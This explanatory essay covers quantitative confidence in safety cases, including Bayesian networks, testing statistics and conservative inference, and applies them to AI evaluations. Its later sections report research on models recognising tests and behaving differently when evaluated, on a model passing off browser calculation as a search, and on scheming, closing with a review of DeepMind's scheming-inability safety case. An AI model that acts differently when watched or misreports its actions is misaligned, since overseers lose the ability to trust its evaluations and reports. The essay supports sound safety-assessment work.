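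The cause is one probability table. In effect, the network calculates:

P(safe) = 0.9 × [1 − 0.2 × P(list incomplete) × P(more information obtainable)]

The 0.2 comes from the table, which gives the argument's premises an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list is incomplete and the engineers could have found out more. Confidence in safety therefore cannot fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, however likely the list is to be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues themselves called this table "very arbitrary".

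Choosing a better entry isn't easy, because somebody has to estimate how likely a system is to be safe when its hazard list has gaps. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, identify this as a general weakness of earlier networks. Confidence in a conclusion includes the chance that it is true even though a premise is false, and that chance is usually impossible to estimate reliably. They leave that chance out and count only the case in which every premise is true. When they applied this to Graydon and Holloway's examples, confidence changed as they expected.

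The result is a lower limit, not an estimate. The 0.09% in the last row of the table means that the argument gives almost no reason to believe the system is safe. It does not mean that the system is almost certainly dangerous, since it may be safe despite the missing hazards.

Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply, but they mainly reply that nobody should calculate anything in such a case. Assessors who give the list only a 0.1% chance of being complete cannot have accepted that it is complete, so the argument is unsound and has to be repaired first. Bloomfield and Rushby give the same answer for arguments in which many strong sub-claims hide a single very weak one.

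This reply works for extreme values but not for moderate ones. Suppose an argument concludes that the engineers have dealt with all 20 hazards. Confidence is 95% for 19 of the hazards and 60% for the last. An assessor might well accept that last sub-claim as true, with reservations, and go on to the calculation. The averaging rule then gives 93%, although confidence in the conclusion cannot be higher than 60%.

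Bloomfield and Rushby suggest two extra warning figures: the product of the confidences in the sub-claims, and 100% minus the sum of the doubts, with a minimum of zero. Here these are 23% and zero. But they would be 36% and zero if all 20 sub-claims were at 95%, so an assessor could not tell from a low figure that one hazard was worse than the rest. Listing the sub-claims from weakest to strongest would show this more simply.

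The soundness check also rules out some of the arguments that people most want to quantify. Assessors who are only 48% confident that a developer will detect every new kind of attack within a day could hardly accept that claim as true. By Bloomfield and Rushby's own standard, the calculation that produced 22% should not have been started, although it still illustrates the arithmetic fairly.

There is little evidence that any of these methods works in practice. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve of them and found only one experiment, with 31 master's students, and one survey of 21 safety experts. They proposed testing whether different assessors get similar answers, and whether systems with low calculated confidence go on to have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method comes with worked examples but has not been tested in either way.

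### Separating doubt from ignorance

A confidence of 50% can mean that there is strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. Six of the twelve methods try to distinguish these cases using Dempster–Shafer theory or a closely related theory. Dempster–Shafer theory divides belief into a part for the claim, a part against it and a part left uncommitted. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of an observer of an indicator light who assigns 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off". The probability that the light is on could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5.

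Herd and colleagues use a related system called subjective logic, which can calculate the three parts from counts of evidence. With r results in favour of a claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eight favourable results and two unfavourable ones give 0.67 for belief, 0.17 for disbelief and 0.17 uncommitted. With 80 and 20, the uncommitted part shrinks to 0.02. The three numbers correspond to a Beta distribution, which builders of Bayesian networks also use to show how much data supports an estimate. Ordinary probability can therefore also distinguish doubt from ignorance, provided the builder keeps the whole distribution and not only its average.

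The dispute is mostly about how to combine several sources. Dempster's original rule multiplies the sources' beliefs, discards every combination in which they contradict each other, and scales up the rest so that it totals 100%. Suppose two engineers investigate an accident. One is 99% sure the cause was bad data, the other is 99% sure it was operator error, and each assigns the remaining 1% to a faulty sensor. The faulty sensor is the only explanation neither has ruled out, so the rule assigns it 100%.

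The rule is too sensitive to small changes in its inputs, although a defender could reasonably answer that the engineers should not have ruled anything out completely. If each engineer instead moves five percentage points from their favourite explanation to "don't know", the sensor falls from 100% to about 1%, and the other two explanations get 48% each.

Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, but these can also give strange results. Graydon and Holloway tried a Dempster–Shafer method on an argument with 21 hazards. When they made the evidence for one hazard very poor, belief that the argument was sufficient fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and belief fell to 0.08.

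Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods struggle because they try to check an argument's logic, weigh objections to it and measure its strength all at once. They may be right, but their own averaging rule is also sensitive to how an assessor divides up the hazards. With two sub-claims at 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the assessor splits the 95% sub-claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They reply that confidence in the parts would normally differ from confidence in the whole, so the assessor would have to make new estimates for the parts.

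### One wrong entry

Bloomfield and Rushby use a small network to show a dependency that simple rules miss. In their example, the claim is that a program is correct because it passed its tests. The test oracle, which decides whether each output is right, comes from the same specification as the program, so a mistake in the specification can cause a fault in the program and also stop the tests from catching it.

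| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| Specification correct | 99% |
| Program correct | 99% with a correct specification, 50% with an incorrect one |
| Specification easy to test | 95% if it is correct, 20% if it is incorrect |
| Oracle correct | With a correct specification, 99% if it is easy to test and 70% if not. With an incorrect one, 2% and 1% |
| Tests passed | For a correct program, 100% with a correct oracle and 50% with a bad one. For an incorrect program, 5% and 30% |

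The reported pass rate for incorrect programs is 33.07%, which gives the likelihood ratio of about 3 mentioned earlier, but the printed tables give a rate of 13.7%. Out of 10,000 programs, 149 are incorrect, of which 99 have a correct specification and 50 have an incorrect one. If nobody has checked whether the specification is easy to test, the oracle is correct for about 97 of the 149 and bad for about 52. The pass rate for incorrect programs is 5% with a correct oracle and 30% with a bad one, so about 4.9 and 15.5 programs pass, for a total of 20.4 out of 149.

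Here are all eight reported results beside the same calculation from the printed tables:

| Result | Reported | From the printed tables |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect program passes | 33.07% | 13.7% |
| Correct program passes | 98.53% | 98.53% |
| Program is correct, after a pass | 99.49% | 99.79% |
| Program is correct, after a failure | 59.21% | 53.0% |
| *If the specification is known to be easy to test:* | | |
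| Incorrect program passes | 13.33% | 7.6% |
| Correct program passes | 99.45% | 99.45% |
| Program is correct, after a pass | 99.85% | 99.91% |
| Program is correct, after a failure | 36.33% | 34.9% |

All eight reported results fit if the 30% entry, for an incorrect program with a bad oracle, was really about 85.7%, which is 0.30 divided by 0.35. This could have happened if someone entered 0.30 for a pass but 0.05 instead of 0.70 for a failure, and the software rescaled the two numbers to add up to 1.

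The error is easy to miss because the entry applies to only about 52 programs in 10,000 and none of the reported figures looks absurd. The error doesn't affect the results for correct programs, and it changes the main result, confidence after a pass, by only 0.3 percentage points.

But the entry does affect what the example seems to show about testing. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from the reported figures that a pass is rather poor evidence. With the printed tables, the likelihood ratio is 7.2 instead of 3, so a pass is more than twice as informative. Their advice to check that the specification is easy to test still holds, but following it reduces the share of incorrect programs that pass by 45% instead of 60%.

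Bloomfield and Rushby say that the relationships between the probabilities they invented matter more than the values themselves. This is reasonable for an illustration, but here a single value changed one of the relationships. In a real safety case, an error in the other direction would make weak tests look strong.

A reviewer with the software could have found the problem in seconds by setting the program to "incorrect" and the oracle to "bad", which should give exactly 30%. Checking every row of a 243-row table this way would take much longer. A written argument makes some errors easier to notice because the writer has to put the important assumptions into words. A reader told that most incorrect programs pass when the oracle is bad would probably have asked why.

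## How much can failure-free tests show about rare failures?

The wrong entry in Bloomfield and Rushby's network was a pass rate for faulty programs. Assessors usually have to guess such rates, but for a claim about how often a system fails they can calculate them. Assume that the tests are independent and come from real use, although real evaluations may include tests that are related, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. If the system fails on a proportion x of occasions, then:

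P(no failures in n tests) = (1 − x)ⁿ

A system that fails once in 1,000 uses therefore has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a failure.

### How many tests does a claim need?

The usual standard is 95% confidence. It requires enough tests that a system exactly at the claimed bound, b, would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − b)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − b) ≈ 3/b

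Here ln is the natural logarithm. A bound of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 failure-free tests, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. If one test fails, the 1 in 1,000 bound requires about 4,740 tests in total.

Many AI evaluations are smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public sets of harmful prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. The largest set in the review has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score on it supports an upper bound of only 1 in 701 on the rate of harmful answers.

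The shop's test allowed at most one wrongful refund in 5,000 conversations. An agent at the shop's safety limit of 1 wrongful refund in 10,000 conversations would pass that test 91% of the time. In the network, an unsafe agent from a good process has only a 10% chance of passing, which is about right for an agent that makes a wrongful refund in 1 of every 1,300 conversations. The 10% figure is therefore reasonable only if unsafe agents are usually far worse than the limit. If many are only slightly worse, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety than the network implies.

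*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that 95% classical confidence means a system worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This is different from the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on the assessor's prior.

A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, it gives:

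P(x ≤ b | n clean tests) = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹

After 1,000 tests without a failure, confidence that the system meets the 1 in 1,000 bound is 63%. Reaching 95% takes 2,994 such tests, one fewer than the classical method. But the uniform prior makes assumptions that few assessors of a finished product would believe: before any tests, it gives a 50% chance that the system fails more than half the time and only a 0.1% chance that it meets the bound.

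### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest targets

Three thousand tests may be affordable, but some safety targets are millions of times stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They used a prior meant to represent ignorance about the failure rate. If a system has run for H hours without failing, this prior gives:

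P(no failure in the next h hours) = H / (H + h)

The system then has an even chance of running for another H hours without failure. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, engineers would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

An assessor who starts with some confidence in the system needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers test a system for 1,000 hours and want an even chance that it will run for a million more without failing. One prior that gives this result puts the chance of surviving a million hours at 45.8% before the test, so the test adds about four percentage points.

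Other evidence of reliability has limits too. Fixing faults as they appear gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. After 40 failures of one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A good record on earlier projects helps only modestly. If a company's methods have succeeded on all n similar projects, and the assessor started with a uniform prior over the success rate, the chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes.

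Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

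Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If an input arrived once a day in use but took a tenth of a second to test, the average wait would fall to 1.3 years. They thought few real-time control systems worked this way. An AI agent that answers messages may be closer to the exception, because its developer can run many simulated conversations at once.

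In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their first paper and agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. The limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and they rejected the common reading that their first paper had set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000.

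### Taking the worst case over the rest of the prior

If the prior matters this much, an assessor should not have to invent parts of it. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and others introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 to remove that need. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

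Suppose the assessor can defend only one statement, that there is a probability t that the failure rate is at most e. The claim is that the rate is at most a larger rate, b. In an invented example, e is 1 in 10,000, b is 1 in 1,000 and t is 90%. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 have a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor has said only that the other 100 have higher rates.

Confidence is lowest when the 900 good systems are as likely as possible to fail a test and the 100 doubtful ones are as likely as possible to pass while still breaking the claim. The good systems must therefore all have a failure rate of exactly e, because more of them would pass at a lower rate. The doubtful ones must all have a rate just above b, because fewer of them would pass at a higher rate, and at b or below they would satisfy the claim.

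After 1,000 clean tests, about 814 of the 900 good systems remain, and about 37 of the 100 doubtful ones. Confidence in the claim is 814/851, or 95.7%. In general:

lowest confidence = t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a more general version that also covers tests with failures. The two-point prior is the least favourable one that the assessor's statement allows, so using it doesn't require anyone to believe that a system's failure rate is one of exactly two values.

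The table shows confidence in the 1 in 1,000 bound under the uniform prior and under the conservative method, with e at 1 in 10,000:

| Clean tests | Uniform prior | Conservative, t = 10% | Conservative, t = 50% | Conservative, t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63.3% | 21.5% | 71.1% | 95.7% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 62.3% | 93.7% | 99.3% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

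For 95% confidence, the assessor needs 830 failure-free tests if t is 90%, 3,270 if it is 50%, and 5,710 if it is 10%. The uniform prior starts with far less confidence than any of these but needs 2,994 tests, fewer than the conservative method needs when t is 50%. Most of the uniform prior's doubt is about high failure rates, which tests soon rule out, whereas the conservative method puts all the doubt on failure rates just above the bound, which take the most tests to rule out.

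Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical method needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. The conservative method needs 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

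The method cannot support a claim stricter than e, however many tests the system passes, because the assessor's statement is consistent with every good system having a rate of exactly e. Claims only slightly weaker than e require many tests. With t at 90% and e at 1 in 10,000, a bound of 1.2 in 10,000 requires about 37,000 clean tests, compared with 25,000 for the classical method.

A Bayesian network could supply t, the prior probability that an agent's rate of wrongful refunds is below 1 in 10,000. In the shop's network, t is 95% after a good process and 70% after a poor one. After 1,000 conversations with no wrongful refunds, the lowest confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would be 97.9% in the first case and 85.2% in the second. But in the worst case, those conversations multiply the odds that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 by only about 2.5, so an error in t largely carries through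 to the result. The conservative method protects against optimism in the unstated parts of the prior, but not against an overconfident t.

### Predicting the next thousand uses

A decision-maker may care less about a bound on the failure rate than about whether the system will complete its next m uses without failing. Salako and Muhammad (2025) extended the method to this question in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. In their version, an assessor can divide the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and give a probability for each. The method also applies when the system has already failed some tests.

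The worst-case prior is different when the question is whether a system will survive its next 1,000 uses. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the system never fails and makes no claim about its failure rate otherwise. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 would be perfect and 100 doubtful. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of survival is lowest if the doubtful systems fail about once in 1,400 uses. Worse systems are more likely to have failed already, and better ones are more likely to survive the next 1,000 uses. At a rate of 1 in 1,400, about 49 of the 100 doubtful systems pass the tests, and about 24 of those also survive the next 1,000 uses. Adding the 900 perfect systems gives a lowest probability of survival of 924/949, or 97.4%. Using the worst-case prior from a different question would give a figure that is too optimistic.

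Salako and Muhammad compared their results with the uniform prior, under which 4,602 failure-free tests give a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 uses. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of failure probability, and took the worst case within each range. The number of tests needed for the same 99% chance rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries. Most of the evidence the uniform prior seemed to provide therefore came from its exact shape.

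After one failure, the same target needs 9,229 tests in total under the uniform prior, and between about 52,000 and 63,000 under the conservative one. If the assessor has given probabilities for only two ranges, one starting at zero, a single failure reduces the lowest chance of survival to zero, because all the good systems could have been perfect and the failure would then leave only the bad ones. To avoid this, the assessor has to justify a further belief, such as a probability that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

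Failure records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a program that decides whether a self-driving car should brake or take other safety action. If the log records the program's errors but not whether each was a missed danger or a false alarm, even an analysis meant to be cautious can overstate the program's reliability.

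### Neural networks and changes of setting

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) is an early proposal for neural networks. Its safety case first uses evidence from development to justify an initial belief about the network's error rate, then uses failure-free operation to increase confidence in that belief.

The framework divides the error rate into three parts to connect it with development work. Some error is unavoidable because the right answer is ambiguous, for instance when two people would label the same image differently. A second part comes from choosing a design that cannot represent the best solution, and the rest comes from training that fails to find the best version of that design. Better design and training can reduce the last two parts. An assessor can use this division to decide which development records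 to look at, but still has to turn those records into t and e. The framework also covers only networks that stay fixed in operation, and its conservative calculation assumes that the mix of inputs does not change.

Real systems move to new settings. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven through winter without failing and will now drive in summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The claim being assessed is that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

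They report that 200 failure-free summer tests alone give a lowest confidence of 84.4%, and that 1,000 failure-free winter tests raise this to 89.9%. These figures seem too high. The formula for a single setting, with t at 80% and 200 tests, gives 82.7%. For both seasons together, a prior that meets all their conditions gives 84.7%. Recalculating has less effect on the estimated value of the old evidence. They estimate that 1,000 winter tests replace about 120 summer tests, and the recalculated figures give about 160. Old evidence is therefore useful, but in this example it loses most of its value when applied to the new setting.

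### Splitting use into situations

A single failure rate can also hide differences between types of request within one setting. In an invented example, the shop's agent wrongly grants 1 in 20 refund requests for damaged goods and makes no other mistakes. If those requests are 2% of conversations, the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If a bad delivery raises their share to 20%, the overall rate rises to 1 in 100, although the agent has not changed.

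Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method that estimates a separate rate for each situation and then combines them:

overall failure rate = sum over situations of P(situation) × failure rate in that situation

When it is uncertain which situation a result came from, the method divides the result among the possible situations. A failure with an 80% chance of belonging to one situation and a 20% chance of belonging to another counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second.

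Herd and colleagues tried this on an image-recognition model that detects people in road scenes. They counted each person as a test:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear weather, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

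The overall figure does not show the problem in fog. The estimate for fog is uncertain because that row has only 22 people, but its 95% range is about 10% to 44%, so the model is almost certainly worse there than in clear daylight. Herd and colleagues suggest either keeping the system out of such conditions or collecting more data on them. Combining the situations again gives the same overall rate of 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty as the single pooled estimate. The extra uncertainty comes from the situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

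This model fails often, so a few examples can reveal a weakness. Rare failures are harder to rule out when use is divided into separate situations, because each situation needs its own tests. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of eight situations, an assessor would need 2,995 clean tests per situation, or about 24,000 in total. Ten features of the setting with three possible values each would produce 59,049 situations, and many would have no data.

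In those situations, the result depends on the prior. CUBICS normally starts with a uniform prior, which is equivalent to two imaginary observations, one success and one failure. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, changing the prior's expected detection rate from 10% to 90% moved the estimate from 21.7% to 28.3%. In clear daylight, the same change made almost no difference. CUBICS does not consider the worst case across possible priors, so a run of failure-free tests in a rare situation could produce the same false reassurance that Salako and Muhammad found with the uniform prior.

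The method also assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays constant, and it gives old results as much weight as new ones, so a long record of good results can hide a decline in the model's performance. It counts every miss equally, whether the person is directly in front of the car or far away and mostly hidden. The overall rate covers only the situations on the list, so it would not include a kind of fraud that the shop has never thought of.

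## What if it is unclear what an evaluation result means?

The calculations for failure-free tests assumed that a system behaves in a test as it does in use. This assumption is often doubtful for AI systems. If it is wrong, nobody knows how often an unsafe system would pass, and running more tests of the same kind does not help. The people building the network still have to enter a number for that probability.

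### Systems that recognise the test

In the shop's network, 10% of unsafe agents from a good process pass the test, and 60% of those from a poor one. Suppose instead that an unsafe agent recognises the test 80% of the time, and that it always passes when it does. Its chances of passing become:

Good process: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.82

Poor process: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.92

Of the 100,000 imagined agents, 3,500 are unsafe with a good process and 9,000 are unsafe with a poor one. Now 2,870 and 8,280 of them pass, or 11,150 in total, along with the same 83,125 safe agents as before:

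P(safe | pass) = 83,125 / (83,125 + 11,150) = 88.2%

The probability that the agent is safe was 87.5% before the test, and the pass has barely changed it. The likelihood ratio for a pass has fallen from 2.07 to 1.07. A failure is also weaker evidence now, because a larger share of the agents that fail are safe ones that failed by chance. After a failure, the probability that the agent is safe is 76% instead of 39%.

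Current models can often recognise tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 conversations and coding sessions came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers scored higher than its predecessors.

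Models may not consider whether they are being tested unless someone asks them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning, in every version of the task. The rate is far higher on other tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. An assessor therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one model or test applies to another.

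A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add a certain kind of label to their code more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detectable mention of being tested from the main model's reasoning, it still used the labels more often in tests, by 7.0%, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65.3%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones from the internal activity of each of the six models studied.

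It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared answers that followed a remark about being in a safety test with answers written after researchers removed the remark. Models refused requests 3.94 percentage points more often with the remark, but a remark about a test of ability made no clear difference.

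Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on one model's internals. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

None of these results gives the shop the number it needs. Its table covers how unsafe agents behave when they recognise a test, but most of the experiments measured ordinary released models, which may have little unsafe behaviour to hide. The 80% in the example also combines the probability that an unsafe agent recognises the test with the probability that it then changes its behaviour. If the agent recognises 80% of tests but changes its behaviour in only 5% of those, a pass still raises the probability of safety to 93.2%, close to the original 93.5%.

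Recognition can also distort the result for safe agents. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has recognized that its actions there have no consequences. The 95% pass rate for safe agents would then be too high, and a failure would be weaker evidence of danger.

When a result is unclear, some evaluators give no verdict rather than guess. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

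### Tests that do not draw out what a system can do

When a system fails at a dangerous task, it may be unable to do it, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Evaluators call the second problem under-elicitation, which is unrelated to eliciting probabilities from experts. In the shop's test, the equivalent is a tester who plays a dishonest customer less skilfully than real fraudsters do.

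The 10% pass rate for unsafe agents from a good process is in doubt here, because it assumes that testers in a good process find most faults. If they are no better than testers in a poor process, the true rate is 60%. The probability that an agent is unsafe, once it has passed and its process has been confirmed as good, is then 3.2% instead of 0.6%.

*EvalDetectBench* shows how much the choice of questions can affect a model's measured ability to recognise tests. An earlier benchmark asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead searched 20 questions for the best combination for each model. They found that the fixed set could understate a model's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between the oldest and newest OpenAI models they tested (0.78 and 0.83). Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance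 on another.

On GPT-5.4, however, the fixed set did about as well as the tailored one. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance which models a fixed set will work poorly on. An assessor therefore can't correct for weak testing by adding a standard allowance to every score.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, which can include published tests, a problem called contamination. Its effect on a safety case depends on what the test measures. If the safety case relies on a system being unable to hack, memorised answers to hacking challenges will make the system look more dangerous than it is, so the error is on the cautious side. In a test of good behaviour, memorised answers make a system look safer.

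The shop's test is of the second kind. The agent passes if it makes at most one wrongful refund in 5,000 conversations. As the previous section showed, an unsafe agent that makes one in every 1,300 conversations has about a 10% chance of passing. Suppose half of the 5,000 conversations were in the agent's training data and it handles all of those correctly. Only the other 2,500 can reveal its fault, so its chance of passing rises to about 43%. By the same reasoning, the 60% entry for a poor process rises to about 85%. A pass then raises the probability of safety to about 90%, instead of 93.5%.

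A model can show this effect without having memorised whole questions. Many published alignment tests ask the model to write its reasoning inside a particular tag, and researchers had long suspected that models learn to associate the tag with tests. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that the most capable quarter of the models it studied behaved slightly differently when the tag was present. This result covers only one cue in one set of tests, so it does not rule out larger effects from other cues or in other tests.

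Contamination is easier to deal with than recognition. The shop can write new conversations, keep them private and compare the agent's results on the old and new ones. If the agent does much better on the old conversations, the shop should ignore those results.

### Use that differs from the test

A test can measure the agent's behaviour accurately and still be a poor guide to what will happen on the website. In the network, "safe" refers only to conversations like those the test represents. If real conversations differ, the doubtful entries are the 80% chance that conditions match and the probabilities of acceptable use when they don't (85% for a safe agent and 5% for an unsafe one).

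OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to measure how accurate forecasts are. The company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes that model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. After release, the company runs the same check on real conversations and compares the two rates of misbehaviour.

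The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, looked at disallowed content whose rate had changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

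The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

An error of that size would make an unsafe agent count as safe. At the forecast rate of 1.7 wrongful refunds of £200 each per 100,000 conversations, the shop would lose £340 in 90 days. At a rate of 35.2, it would lose £7,040, which is more than its £5,000 limit.

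Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mostly to the simulation, which did not reproduce tools such as web search faithfully. With a faithful simulation, changes in users' conversations would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. That is encouraging, but the study followed successive versions of one chat product. A shop introducing its first agent could see a much larger change in conversations, because customers may not talk to a machine the way they talked to staff.

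### When ten passes count as one

An assessor might hope to overcome a weak test by running several. How much this helps depends on what the tests have in common. Suppose the agent passes ten tests, each with the original pass rates. The table shows how many of the 100,000 imagined agents pass all ten, under three assumptions about how the tests are related:

| Relation between the tests | Safe agents that pass all ten | Unsafe agents that pass all ten | Remaining doubt |
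|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ignoring the process | 52,389 | 5 | 0.01% |
| Independent once the process is known | 52,389 | 54 | 0.10% |
| The same test ten times | 83,125 | 5,750 | 6.5% |

In the first row, the assessor uses the average pass rate for unsafe agents, 46%. The number of safe agents that pass is 87,500 × 0.95¹⁰, and the number of unsafe ones is 12,500 × 0.46¹⁰, or about 5.

This is a mistake, because the quality of the process affects all ten tests. Unsafe agents from a good process almost never pass all ten, while those from a poor process do so far more often than the average pass rate implies. The network should therefore calculate the two groups separately: 3,500 × 0.10¹⁰ + 9,000 × 0.60¹⁰, or about 54 unsafe agents that pass every test. Ignoring the shared process makes the remaining doubt ten times too small.

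In the third row, the ten tests use the same questions and the agent gives the same answers each time, so the last nine passes add no evidence.

An agent's ability to recognise tests can be another shared cause of its results. Suppose 80% of unsafe agents always recognise such tests and therefore always pass, while the other 20% never do. All 10,000 agents in the first group pass all ten tests, along with about 11 of the rest. The probability that an agent with ten passes is unsafe is then 10,011/62,400, or 16%, up from 12.5% before any testing. Ten passes raise this probability because a safe agent has only a 60% chance of passing them all. If the agents that recognised the tests failed as often as safe ones, the probability would be 10.3%.

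### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Most of these problems arose in a published review of a real safety case. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

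*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision.

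The reviewers first looked for exceptions to the theory that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the people responsible had access to an important system and weren't hiding anything, and the ordinary checks failed.

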